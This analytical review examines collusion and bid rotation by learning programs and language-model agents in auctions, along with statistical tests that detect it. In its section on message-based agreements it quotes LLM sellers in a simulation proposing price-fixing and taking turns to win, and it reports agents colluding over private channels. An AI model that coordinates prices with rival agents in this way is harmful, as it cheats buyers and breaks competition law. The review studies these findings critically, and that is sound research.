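The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. In second-price auctions, the programs ended up bidding 95 cents, which was the competitive bid and the highest available. In first-price auctions, the seller received 24 cents on average, less than the 77 cents that GPT-4 agents given the low-bid text paid.

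Bids in first-price auctions still settled at low levels when the researchers let the programs try only the bids just above and below their current one. This restriction tested whether bids stay low because the programs rarely find a profitable higher bid. If both programs bid 20 cents, each makes 40 cents a round on average. Bidding 25 cents would raise that to 75 cents, but randomly trying 80 cents would make only 20, so a program might conclude that higher bids are less profitable. Under the restriction, half the possible experiments were profitable.

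The programs do learn that outbidding is profitable, but they do not stay at the higher bids. Suppose both are bidding 30 cents and one learns that 35 cents wins every time. The other loses every round, so its estimate for 30 cents falls and it tries other bids until it also reaches 35. Each then wins half the time, as before, but pays more. Both estimates for 35 cents gradually fall below the earnings the programs recorded at 30, and the bids drift back down. In simulations where the programs never stopped experimenting, the bids moved up and down among several low levels.

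In a second-price auction, bids don't fall back in this way, because the winner pays the loser's bid and gains nothing by lowering its own.

These programs kept no record of past rounds beyond their estimates, and they were not designed to punish a rival. Low bids that last for a million rounds therefore do not prove a threat of retaliation. The GPT-4 agents might have gone through a similar cycle, outbidding each other for a while and then returning to bids that their notes recorded as more profitable. Checking this would require the round-by-round bids.

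Feedback is the main difficulty in applying this explanation to language-model agents. In the simulations that led to low bids, a program learned only whether it had won and what it had earned. Competition returned when Banchio and Skrzypacz also told the programs the lowest bid that would have won, because the programs could then update their estimates for every bid after every round. If a rival had moved to 35 cents, a program could calculate that a bid of 30 cents would now earn nothing. Its estimate for 30 cents dropped, which removed the incentive to return to that bid.

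The GPT-4 agents received this information too and still bid low with one of the two texts. Feedback that stops Q-learning programs from bidding low therefore does not reliably stop language models from doing so, possibly because the modified programs had to apply the information to every possible bid, whereas a language model finds it in a long list of past rounds and may make little use of it. Banchio and Skrzypacz also warned that the information could backfire with programs that remember recent bids, as the GPT-4 agents could, because such programs could learn to use it to coordinate. All 24 runs included the feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether it raised the agents' bids, lowered them or made no difference.

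The effect of information varies even among Q-learning programs. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated search engines' advertising auctions, which use a version of second-price rules, with bidders who differed from one another. The auctioneer earned substantially more when the programs had less detailed information about rival bids.

A reserve price had a more predictable effect. A reserve of 20 cents shifted the first-price bids upwards, roughly as if the researchers had cut off the lower part of the original distribution. But the programs could also stay out of an auction by bidding below the reserve, and this can help them coordinate. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let programs opt out of auctions that had no reserve, the programs settled more often on the lowest possible price.

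### More bidders

In theory, restraint is harder to sustain as the number of bidders grows, because each gets a smaller share of the proceeds and has more to gain by breaking ranks. Suppose N bidders share a $1 item at a price close to zero. Each expects to make 1/N dollars a round. With a discount factor of δ, that income is worth (1/N) / (1 − δ) in total. A bidder who offers one cent more than the others makes almost $1 at once, but earns nothing later if the others respond by competing in full. Holding back is worthwhile only if:

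δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

The threshold is 1/2 with two bidders, 2/3 with three and 9/10 with ten.

Tolety (2025), in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, compared a theoretical model of this general kind with the behaviour of language models. In repeated Dutch auctions, bidders who could not communicate decided when to accept a payout posted by a platform. They therefore benefited from high prices, as suppliers do in procurement. Tolety derived an exact threshold above which coordination can last, then simulated the auctions with several language models. Prices were consistently above the competitive level when there were few bidders, and bidding became competitive as the number of bidders rose, in line with the theory.

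Tolety reports that the models coordinated in two ways. Some timed their acceptance around a focal point, an obvious choice such as a round number that bidders can settle on without discussion. Others followed patient strategies that were consistent with the incentives in the theory.

This is the only result so far that links low competition among language-model bidders to a formal condition for coordination, which makes it more informative about motives than an average bid. However, the return to competition could also happen without coordination, which weakens it as evidence of coordination. Suppose bidders with no costs each choose, at random and independently, a payout between $0 and $1 at which to accept, and the payout rises until someone takes it. The lowest of N such choices averages 1/(N + 1), which is 33 cents with two bidders and 9 cents with ten. The price falls towards the competitive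 level because a larger group is more likely to include someone who accepts early. Agreement on a focal point is also ambiguous, since copies of the same model may pick the same round number without responding to each other.

The Q-learning simulations gave similar results, with exceptions. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a third program to the first-price auction, low bids became harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99 but returned at 0.999. They also added an outside bid, drawn at random between $0 and $1, to the auction with two programs. This raised the programs' bids, mostly to 60 or 65 cents, although they would have profited most by bidding 50 cents each.

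Evidence from posted-price markets is mixed on whether more sellers make high prices harder to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports ten runs at each market size with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting high prices, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers never reached them within 1,000 rounds. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that adding firms did not by itself lower prices. One kind of agent held prices steadily at the permitted maximum with four firms but not with three. Those were single runs, so they show that high prices can survive with more firms but not how often. Neither study involved an auction, and Fish and colleagues' auctions had only two bidders, so we don't know whether adding a third GPT-4 agent would have restored the 23 cents the seller lost.

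### Sellers in an energy auction

In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) found that prices rose in a larger group. They simulated a double auction in which households with solar panels sell spare electricity to their neighbours. The auction had ten buyers and ten sellers and ran for 100 rounds, each representing a day. GPT-5-mini chose every bid and asking price.

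A household that failed to trade with a neighbour could still sell to the utility at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour or buy from it at 20 cents, so any price in between benefited both sides. Everyone who traded in a round paid or received the same price, halfway between the last matched bid and the last matched asking price. Each agent's prompt contained its role, the utility's prices, its own last ten bids and results, and an instruction to maximise its gains over future rounds. The prompt did not mention cooperation, and the agents could not message each other.

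The price rose steadily from about 14 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and was still rising at the end. A buyer's saving compared with buying from the utility fell from 6 cents to 2, while a seller's gain rose from 4 cents to 8. The amount of electricity traded stayed high, so the higher price mainly moved money from buyers to sellers. In a separate simulation with simple learning programs, the price levelled off at about 16.5 cents. Lotfi and colleagues compare both results with an equilibrium price of 15 cents, the midpoint between the utility's two prices.

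They attribute the rise to the sellers' growing confidence. After each successful sale, the sellers had reason to think buyers would accept a slightly higher price, and buyers did, because saving 2 cents is better than saving nothing. This explanation does not require the sellers to coordinate.

The competitive benchmark of 15 cents is also doubtful. Supply and demand were equal in the simulation, so every seller could sell everything it had. Suppose all 20 households name a price of 18 cents. If one buyer bids 17 instead, it fails to trade and pays the utility 20. If one seller asks for 19, it also fails to trade and gets 10 from the utility, and if it asks for 17, it sells no more than before. No household can gain by changing only its own price, so 18 cents is an equilibrium of a single round, as is 12 cents or any other price between 10 and 20.

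Bidders who hold back in a first-price or procurement auction must pass up chances to take business from a rival. The sellers in this market had no such chances, because every seller had a buyer. The rising price shows that language models on one side of a market can gain steadily at the expense of identical models on the other side, which could matter a great deal to households. But the price increase is weak evidence that the sellers competed less hard with each other than theory predicts.

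### Procurement

Two studies of procurement used learning programs that are not language models, and they reached different conclusions.

In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, a paper for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Tai (2026) simulated two Q-learning suppliers that competed for the same contract 100,000 times. The suppliers had no costs. They could make offers from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6, and each could base its offer on what both had offered in the previous round. Tai takes the competitive offer to be 1/6. Across 100 simulations, the average offer at the end was about 0.6.

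The steps between possible offers are coarse, like the 10-cent steps in Rawat's simulations, so more than one offer is consistent with competition. Two suppliers that both offer 2/6 earn 1/6 each on average, and neither would earn more by cutting its offer to 1/6. But the average offer of 0.6 is nearly twice 2/6, so the offers were inflated even by that standard. When Tai added a third supplier, the average fell to about 2/6. This was still above the competitive level, because each of three suppliers earns only 1/9 at that price and would earn more by cutting its offer to 1/6. The programs' final strategies also suggested that they punished undercutting.

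Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game*, found much less coordination. Their suppliers had only two choices, a fair price and a higher collusive one, and earned nothing at the collusive price if anyone else charged the fair price. The researchers tested five learning algorithms. Under four of them, two equal suppliers both charged the collusive price between 3% and 16% of the time.

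The exception was UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm whose suppliers jointly set collusive prices 58% of the time. UCB chooses the option with the best plausible payoff, without randomness, so identical copies that start in the same position always make the same choice. In effect, neither supplier found out what it would earn by undercutting the other. With five suppliers of unequal strength, joint collusive pricing fell to 8% for UCB and to 2% or less for the other algorithms.

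The two studies differ in the prices the programs could choose, the information they received and the algorithms themselves, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. In both, the programs coordinated less when there were more suppliers. Neither study is good evidence about language models, because these start with general knowledge of how auctions work and don't need 100,000 rounds of trial and error.

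Apart from Tolety's Dutch auctions, there seems to be no published experiment that uses language models as suppliers in a repeated procurement auction and compares their offers with the competitive benchmark.

The nearest study is *ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which modelled China's national drug procurement, in which firms submit sealed offers and several of the lowest can win. It used data on 325 drugs and tried to reproduce the real outcomes, with agents based on the language model Qwen3-235B making the firms' offers. The agents' offers matched the actual winners 66% of the time, compared with 75% for programs trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Each experiment covered a single round of procurement, and the researchers did not measure collusion. Agreement with past results would not reveal collusion, because the real offers may themselves have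 been too high.

The procurement stage in *Market-Bench* is an ordinary auction in which retailers bid for stock and the highest bids win. The researchers recorded profits, sales and how efficiently each of 20 models bid, but did not compare the bids with a competitive benchmark. Qwen3 30B-A3B won no stock in any of the ten runs because it failed to produce a valid bid. Someone looking for collusion in bidding records could mistake such a bidder for a cartel member that has agreed to stay out.

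## Taking turns: what bid rotation is and how to recognise it

The experiments on low bids leave open whether the agents took turns winning. A record of bids fits the description of bid rotation when it has three marks:

- The winners alternate more often than chance would explain.
- The losing bids are not serious attempts to win.
- The price is below the competitive benchmark or, in procurement, above it.

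A losing bid is serious if the bidder could reasonably have expected it to win at a profit. If recent rounds of the $1 auction went for about 50 cents, a bid of 49 cents may be serious, but a bid of 5 cents is not.

### Why a single mark is not enough

Ordinary competition can produce perfect alternation. Suppose that after each round of the $1 auction, the loser raises its bid to one cent above the winning bid, while the winner repeats its bid. If the price starts at 30 cents, the winners alternate for about 70 rounds while the price climbs to nearly $1. The average price is about 65 cents, so an observer who checked only the winners and the average price would wrongly conclude that the agents were rotating. The losing bids show that they were competing, because each one falls short by a single cent and the loser raises it in the next round.

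Low losing bids can have explanations other than bid rotation. A bidder who values the item at 20 cents will not bid more than that, even against a rival who values it at $1. Companies may also rig bids without taking turns, by agreeing that one of them always wins and pays the others to submit cover bids.

A low price is compatible with any order of winners, as the 77-cent average in the GPT-4 auctions illustrates.

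### Schemes for taking turns

In the simplest scheme, bidders follow a fixed order. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe such a scheme for two bidders in an appendix on the theory of repeated auctions. One bidder wins the odd rounds and the other the even rounds. With bids in steps of 5 cents, the designated winner bids 10 cents and the other bids 5. If the wrong bidder ever wins, both bid 95 cents from then on.

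Banchio and Skrzypacz doubt that bidders could agree without talking that one will win the odd rounds and the other the even rounds. They suggest a more realistic scheme in which both bidders make the same bid in the first auction and a coin toss picks the winner. After that, whoever won the last auction lets the other bidder win the next one.

Two agents can take turns by following a fixed order or by having the last winner step back, and the record of winners looks the same either way until something interrupts the pattern. Suppose agent A wins the odd rounds and agent B the even ones, but B fails to submit a valid bid in round 8, so A wins rounds 7 and 8. Under a fixed order, A also wins round 9. If the last winner steps back, B wins it. With three or more bidders, stepping back is not enough, because the remaining bidders still need a way to decide which of them wins.

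When bidders' values change from round to round, a rotation that depends on past wins can recover some of the value that a strict rotation wastes. Banchio and Skrzypacz draw on theoretical work that includes Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004), on tacit collusion among bidders who observe only who won, and Aoyagi (2003), on bid rotation in repeated auctions.

A simple version works in pairs of rounds. Both bidders compete in the first round of each pair, and the loser wins the second at a price near zero. Suppose their private values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. If the bidder with the higher value always wins the first round, the item is worth an average of 67 cents to the winner of that round and 50 cents to the winner of the second. The average over both rounds is about 58 cents, compared with 50 cents under a fixed order.

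Bids also fall in the open round, because winning it means giving up the next one, which is worth about 50 cents on average. A bidder with a value of 80 cents is only about 30 cents better off winning now than waiting, and a bidder with a value of 40 cents would rather lose.

Rotation looks different under second-price rules. The designated winner can bid 95 cents and still pay only 5, because the other bidder's bid sets the price. An observer who saw only the winning bids would think the auction was competitive.

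The Q-learning programs in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations did not take turns. They ended up bidding equally, because a program that kept losing would earn nothing and eventually try a higher bid. They also kept no record of who had won the last auction, so they could not have learned a rule that depended on it.

In a rotation, the designated loser could simply stay out of the auction. To test the effect of allowing this, Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the programs extra bids between −30 cents and zero, which amounted to not taking part. No simulation ended with a program abstaining, but the lowest price, 5 cents, became more common. A 5-cent bid wins only about 5% of the time against a rival that picks positive bids at random, but almost 30% of the time if the rival's random choices include staying out. The programs were therefore more likely to learn early that 5 cents could win.

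Language-model agents usually have the record of wins and losses that these programs lacked, so they could follow a rule based on who won last.

### Counting how often the winner changes

Suppose two equally strong bidders meet in 20 auctions, and each outcome is independent of the others. Either bidder can win the first auction. For perfect alternation, the winner must then change 19 times in a row, with a probability of one half each time:

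(1/2)^19 = 1/524,288

If two bidders are equally likely to win each auction, regardless of who won before, the probability that they alternate perfectly over 20 auctions is about 2 in a million. Real records rarely show perfect alternation, so it is more useful to count how often the winner changes. By chance alone, the winner would change 9.5 times on average in 20 auctions. The probability of 14 or more changes is about 3%, and the probability of 15 or more is about 1%.

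Unequal strength makes alternation less likely. If one bidder wins each auction with probability p, the winner changes from one auction to the next with probability:

2p(1 − p)

If two bidders compete and each auction's result is independent of the last, the winner changes from one auction to the next with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is one bidder's chance of winning. For a bidder who wins 80% of the time, this is 32%, and it is never more than 50%. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, use this limit to study how often language models change their moves in repeated games. With three bidders who are equally likely to win, the winner changes two thirds of the time by chance, so an observer should also check whether the winners follow a regular order.

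Counting how often the winner changes is less sensitive to schemes based on pairs of rounds. If the loser of each open round wins the next one, the winner always changes within a pair but only half the time between pairs. The average is then 14.5 changes in 20 auctions, which is suspicious but not conclusive. Checking the pairs directly is a better test, because the probability that each bidder wins exactly one auction in each of the ten pairs by chance is 1 in 1,024.

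An observer who tests many pairs of bidders will find unusual patterns by chance. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) corrects for this in a study of 200,065 public works contracts in the Philippines. Its test, like the count of changes, needs only the names of the bidders and the winner of each tender. It assumes that every bidder in a tender is equally likely to win, and looks for firms that win unusually often when a particular competitor also bids. For example, if two firms meet in ten tenders with four bidders each, each firm would win 2.5 on average. The probability that a given one of them wins eight or more is about 1 in 2,400.

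This test is designed to find firms that keep losing to the same competitor, so it would miss a simple rotation. If two firms alternate over 20 two-bidder tenders, each wins ten, the number expected by chance. Villamil and Kertész note that firms may alternate if their reward for losing is a later contract, and may lose repeatedly if they receive payments or subcontracts instead. They warn that differences in cost or capacity can produce the same patterns without collusion.

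### Alternation that nobody planned

Two agents can alternate wins perfectly without either intending to. Suppose an item is worth 10 to both, and bids are whole numbers. Each agent raises its bid by 1 after losing and lowers it by 1 after winning. One starts at 5 and the other at 6.

| Round | Agent A's bid | Agent B's bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | A | 6 |
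| 3 | 5 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | A | 6 |

The pattern continues indefinitely, and each agent makes a profit of 4 every other round. The price is clearly below the benchmark. With whole-number bids, two agents competing in a single auction could both bid 8, 9 or 10, but they would not both bid 6, because either could bid 7 and win for certain.

The agents' rule is a natural one, since an agent that has won may have paid too much and one that has lost may have bid too little. The GPT-4 agent whose prompt Fish and colleagues printed behaved somewhat like this when it cut its bid sharply after winning the first round.

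The losing bids make this example hard to classify. The loser could have won at a profit by bidding 7, so it could have competed harder. But it was following a rule that does not depend on whether it is the rival's turn, and it lost by the smallest possible margin.

The price level can help show whether bidders arranged to take turns. Since one agent raises its bid by 1 whenever the other lowers its bid by 1, the sum of the two bids never changes. Agents that start at 5 and 6 therefore stay at a price of 6, while agents that start at 8 and 9 alternate at a competitive price of 9. Bidders who had arranged to take turns would have no reason to pay 6 when 2 would beat a bid of 1.

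An experimenter can also restart the agents from different bids. If A starts at 3 and B at 8, the rule makes B win three times in a row, at prices of 8, 7 and 6, before the alternation begins. Agents following a rotation would take turns from the start, or as soon as they had seen who won the first round.

Budget pacing can also lead two agents to alternate wins if each can afford about half the items, even though each is only trying to stay within its budget.

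In procurement, a common innocent cause of alternating wins is that the last winner is still busy with its contract. Suppose there are two suppliers, and a job costs a supplier $40 if that supplier is free and $60 if it is still working on the previous job. The free supplier can win by offering just under $60, and the busy one cannot beat that without making a loss. If each job lasts until just after the next auction, the suppliers take turns winning. Both are bidding seriously, and the buyer pays the competitive price for a single auction with these costs.

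### The near-tie test

Counting who wins cannot distinguish busy suppliers from a cartel. In *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) address this by looking only at auctions where the best two offers were almost equal. A busy supplier may lose most auctions because its costs are higher, but when its offer happens to be very close to a rival's, it should win about as often as a supplier that is free.

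Suppose the rival's offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $50 and $90. A supplier with spare capacity that offers $55 wins 87.5% of the time, and a busy one that offers $85 wins 12.5% of the time. But when the rival's offer is within a dollar of the supplier's own, it is just as likely to be above as below, so both kinds of supplier win half of their near ties.

More generally, let D(b) be the probability that an offer of b wins. If the rival's offer is within a small distance ε of b, the supplier's chance of winning is:

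[D(b) − D(b + ε)] / [D(b − ε) − D(b + ε)]

This approaches one half as ε shrinks, provided that D falls smoothly as the offer rises. The test then compares the suppliers on each side of the near ties:

β = average backlog of narrow losers − average backlog of narrow winners

Backlog is the amount of work a supplier has recently won. Under competition, β should be close to zero. In a rotation it should be positive, because suppliers that have recently won let others win. Backlog does not need to be a perfect measure of how busy a supplier is.

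Kawai and colleagues first checked the method on auctions for school milk contracts in Ohio, where the state had charged three dairies with collusion. These dairies let the incumbent, the firm that had supplied the school district the year before, keep its contract rather than taking turns. Incumbents' overall win rate did little to reveal this. Outside two years when the cartel broke down, incumbents won about 86% of the auctions in which only the accused dairies bid, compared with 81% of those in which none of them did. Among the accused dairies, however, narrow winners were 38 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be incumbents. Among the other firms, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance.

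The researchers then applied the test to about 11,000 public works auctions in northern Japan. Measured against each firm's own average, the backlog of narrow losers was 0.14 standard deviations larger than that of narrow winners. The gap rose to 0.24 among high bids, where collusion is more likely, with no clear gap among low bids. As a check, the researchers also compared bidders who narrowly finished second with those who narrowly finished third, a difference that should not matter to a cartel, and again found no clear gap.

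No authority had charged the Japanese firms with colluding in these auctions. The results are good evidence that the outcomes of close auctions depended on past wins, but they do not prove an agreement. Kawai and colleagues recommend using the test to choose which markets to investigate.

### Applying the test to agents' bids

The same method works on a log of bids by language-model agents. An analyst selects the rounds in which the two bids were close, perhaps within 2 cents on a $1 item, and counts how often the previous round's winner won again. Suppose 40 of 300 rounds qualify. If the rounds were independent, the previous winner should win about 20 of them, and the chance of it winning six or fewer would be about 4 in a million.

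This count should exclude rounds with identical bids, because a coin toss decides them. Including them would pull the result towards one half whatever the agents were doing.

Rounds within a run are not independent, because each agent sees the same growing record. It is safer to calculate one result per run and compare many runs. If the previous loser won most of the near ties in all 12 runs, the probability of this by chance would be at most 1 in 4,096.

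The test fails when losers bid far below the winner. If the designated winner bids 50 cents and the other agent bids 5, there are no near ties to compare, even if the agents rotate perfectly. The same problem arises when the designated loser abstains. Kawai and colleagues point out that if a cartel avoids near ties to escape detection, it leaves an unusual gap between the winning bid and the others, which another test can pick up.

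The test can also give false alarms. Kawai and colleagues note that the chance of winning may not change smoothly with the bid when every bidder knows the others' costs and bidding is free. The repeated $1 auction has both features. When agents outbid each other by a cent at a time, the previous loser wins every near tie, even though they are competing hard. The agents that alternate between 5 and 6 would also fail the test without having planned anything.

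Private values that change every round would make the near-tie test more reliable, because bids would vary more smoothly and an agent could not easily predict whether it would land just above or just below its rival. The analyst should still examine how the price moves and how agents respond to losing, because the near-tie test alone cannot distinguish rotation from a habit of raising bids after a loss.

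### Can language models take turns without messages?

Most of the evidence on turn-taking comes from simple games rather than auctions. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players choose between two options and earn something only if they choose the same one, but each prefers a different option. If they play repeatedly, they can easily share the gains by alternating between the two.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. According to the summary of their results in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round of the Battle of the Sexes, while people typically learn to take turns. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

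*FAIRGAME* (2025) found that by the end of this game, pairs of Claude 3.5 agents were choosing the same option almost every time, GPT-4o agents did so less reliably, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. Choosing the same option doesn't show that players are taking turns, because two players who always choose the first player's favourite are also perfectly coordinated. Similarly, an auction that the same bidder always wins is orderly but has no rotation.

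A single agent's moves can also suggest turn-taking where there is none. Lorè and colleagues had four small models play ten-round games against copies of themselves. One game was Snowdrift, in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. When the agents could not send messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B changed their move every round in 583 of 600 games. In 88% of those games, they changed in step, so that both gave way in one round and both held firm in the next. They took turns in only the other 12%, and the equivalent share for Granite 3.3 8B was 20%.

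Copies of a model act alike partly because they face the same situation and nothing distinguishes them. An auction may make it easier for them to start taking turns, because even if two agents make identical bids, one wins and the other loses, and their records differ from then on. An agent could use that difference to decide whose turn it is.

Without such a difference, agents need another way to decide who goes first. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents frequently failed to agree on an order. Agents do better when there is an obvious choice, known as a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often matched or outperformed people at settling on focal points without communication.

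Group size also seems to matter. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without messages, after telling them that the other players were running the same model. Two frontier models consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium in two-player games, but performance fell substantially in team games with four or more agents. One-round games cannot show turn-taking, but these results suggest that rotation would be harder to establish among several bidders than between two.

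*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) contains the closest test of turn-taking between rivals. In one of its games, two sellers each choose a regular price, a promotion or a price war every round. If they played only once, both would promote. In the cooperative pattern, they take turns promoting, and if one breaks the pattern, the other responds with a two-round price war. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played this game 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time, and could not exchange messages.

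The researchers described the alternating pattern in the prompt and told each agent to expect its rival to follow it. They compared three ways of choosing a move. Agents that chose directly, with the model's reasoning switched off, matched the pattern in none of the rounds from 190 to 200. Agents that first predicted the rival's next move did no better. A third group inferred the rival's strategy, simulated different plans against it, and picked the best. These agents matched the pattern every time.

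The score counted only the exact moves prescribed for each round, so agents that alternated in the opposite order would also have scored zero. Even so, the contrast suggests that knowing about a rotation is not enough for an agent to carry it out, and that planning several rounds ahead makes a large difference. The prompt supplied the pattern, so the contrast does not show that agents would discover it themselves.

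Taking turns is harder in a first-price auction than in the Battle of the Sexes. In that game, a player who knows which option to expect from the other does best to choose the same option, even in a single round. In an auction, a bidder who expects the designated winner to bid 10 cents can bid 11 and win the item. The promotion game is closer to an auction, because at least one seller could gain in the current round by abandoning the pattern.

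People have also rotated without messages in more complicated auctions. In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk ran laboratory auctions in which bidders openly raised their bids on two items at once. When the two items were worth more together than separately, pairs of bidders often took turns buying both at low prices. Without this bonus, most bidders divided the items within each auction instead.

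In one of their numerical examples, the bonus for owning both items makes taking turns worth more than splitting them. One bidder values the items at 38 and 8, the other at 36 and 29, and owning both adds 50 for either bidder. If each takes one item, the total value is at most 67. Both items together are worth 96 to the first bidder and 115 to the second, so taking turns winning both yields an average of 105.5 per auction if the values stay the same.

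In the $1 auction, taking turns offers no comparable advantage, because bidders earn just as much on average by tying at the same low price. Finding no rotation there would therefore not show that agents can't or won't rotate in other auctions.

No published experiment appears to measure turn-taking by language-model bidders in a first-price auction without messages. Researchers have so far found rotation only among agents that could message each other. A record of who won each round of the GPT-4 auctions would be enough for a first check. Over 300 rounds, chance would produce about 150 changes of winner, and more than about 167 in a run would be a reason to examine the losing bids.

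## Agreements made in messages

Suppose three suppliers compete for the same repair job every month. The job costs each of them $80, and the buyer will pay up to $100. The suppliers would do well if one bid $96, the other two bid $98, and they took turns making the low bid. Without messages, each has to guess whose turn it is. If each independently bids $96 with a one-in-three chance each month, exactly one does so in 44% of months, none do in 30%, and two or three do in 26%.

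If suppliers can message each other, one can propose who wins this month and who wins next. If the others accept, they have an explicit agreement and no longer need to guess. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and bind nobody. Messages help the suppliers choose a pattern but give them no reason to keep to it, since a supplier that has promised to lose can still offer $95 and take the job.

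Suppliers can also use messages to share information that their offers don't reveal. In the earlier example of two suppliers with private costs between $0 and $1, taking turns at a price of $1 gave them an average cost of 50 cents. If they told each other their true costs, whichever had the lower cost could do each job, and the average cost would fall to 33 cents. The buyer would pay $1 either way. But each would be tempted to understate its cost to win more often, whereas a fixed rotation works even if they don't trust each other's figures.

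A message channel also lets suppliers complain when one of them undercuts the others. Without an explanation, the others can't tell whether that supplier cheated, misread the record or had lower costs that month. If they can ask, they may be able to restore the old price without a price war.

Messages also make a bidding record easier to interpret. A series of auctions in which the loser always bids one cent less than the winner looks like hard competition, but a message from the winner telling the loser what to bid would indicate a rotation with cover bids.

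### Sellers who proposed taking turns

Language models have proposed such arrangements without instructions to do so. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* (2025), a blog post, describes an eight-round simulated double auction in which language models played all three buyers and all three sellers. The simulation adapts *BAZAAR* (2025), a benchmark in which agents trade without messages. Each buyer has a private value and each seller a private cost. In this version, these values and costs cluster around a common point, which leaves less room for profitable trades. Matched pairs trade at the midpoint, as in the simulated metals market described earlier.

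The adaptation added a chat, which the prompt compared to WhatsApp. An agent could write privately to any buyer or seller that accepted messages, or stay silent. The prompt told each agent to maximise its total profit over the session and did not suggest a use for the chat.

OpenAI's o3 model then read the game logs and scored them out of 10 for illegality. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 62% for o4-mini, 51% for o3 itself, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, reached 71%, compared with 26% for DeepSeek V3, which does not. However, Grok 3 Mini reached only 30% even with its reasoning set to high.

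In some messages, sellers clearly proposed bid rotation. A GPT-4o seller wrote to another, "This round: you set 71, I set 70", and said that the other would win the next round. An o4-mini seller planned to ask 79, asked a rival to stay at 80 or above, and offered to swap places afterwards. Each sender designated a winner and assigned the other seller a cover bid, here a slightly higher asking price. Sellers also complained about low prices. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote that a rival's "aggressive pricing" was "hurting all sellers" and suggested a minimum of 80.

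Other proposals that o3 described as rotation were agreements on prices. In bid rotation the other bidders give up the sale, but here several sellers could trade in the same round. A Grok 4 seller wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". In another game, a Gemini 2.5 Pro seller assigned asking prices of 65, 66 and 67 and predicted three high-priced trades. If the buyers had bid 90, 80 and 70, the seller at 65 would have traded at 77.50, the seller at 66 at 73 and the seller at 67 at 68.50. By swapping asking prices, the sellers could take turns trading with the highest-bidding buyer, and none would have to give up a sale.

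### What the illegality scores leave open

The percentages are a poor measure of how often sellers formed cartels, because o3 also gave high scores for bargaining between a buyer and a seller. A Grok 3 Beta agent scored 9 for agreeing with a particular buyer that both would name a price of 55. A DeepSeek R1 seller scored 10 after telling a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at 32. The bid of 50 and asking price of 14 make sense because the auction matches very high bids and very low asking prices first, and the midpoint gives the two agents the price they want.

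In one case, a DeepSeek V3 seller scored 9 for an arrangement with a buyer that would clear below rival sellers' price floors. Such a deal takes business from those rivals, which is closer to competition than to a cartel. Both DeepSeek examples come from a version of the game in which agents could not message others in the same role, so the sellers had no direct way to agree among themselves.

The scorer also seems to have made at least one clear mistake. It described a DeepSeek V3 agent as making a private agreement with another seller, but in the quoted message the agent asks the recipient to bid 49, and only a buyer would bid. The post reports no comparison with human ratings and quotes only selected examples.

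A high score does not require the other sellers to agree. The post lists a Mistral Medium 3 agent and a Grok 3 Mini agent under the same game number, each with a score of 9. The Mistral agent had urged sellers to ask 48, and the Grok agent had urged 16 or 17. These messages may come from different rounds, but sellers promoting such different prices have not necessarily agreed on either. The shared game number also suggests that different models played together. If so, a model's percentage depends partly on its partners.

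The prompt may also have encouraged the proposals. It told each agent to act "solely as an execution algorithm" and said that another system handled risk checks and broader strategy. An agent could take this to mean that someone else would check whether its conduct was legal. A real firm might well write such a prompt, so the result is still relevant. But the percentages could be lower under a prompt that made the agent responsible for obeying the law. The post leaves testing a direct ban on price coordination to future work.

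The post's largest gap is that it does not report who won each round or at what price, so it does not show that any pair of sellers carried out a rotation. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote that the group had pushed prices from 66 to 83, but an agent's own account is weak evidence, and costs or bids might have produced the same rise. The *BAZAAR* games had no chat, but they can't serve as a control because they had four buyers and four sellers and lasted 30 rounds. The post is good evidence that several models will propose rotation to their rivals when told only to make a profit, but it is little evidence of how often rotation happens or what it costs buyers.

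### Checking whether agents keep their word

Researchers could use the logs of such a game to check whether sellers carried out a plan. A message that names the next winner is a prediction they can compare with the outcome of the round. If three sellers are equally likely to ask the lowest price, a prediction is right by chance a third of the time, and four correct predictions in a row would happen by chance 1 time in 81. Researchers would also need to check that the losing sellers could have undercut the winner at a profit.

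Agents' messages can be a poor guide to what they do. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents with a shared goal, such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. The researchers opened a private channel between two agents in each team. To measure collusion, they had GPT-5.4 rate the agents' messages from 0 to 5 and separately calculated whether the pair had gained an advantage over the rest of the team.

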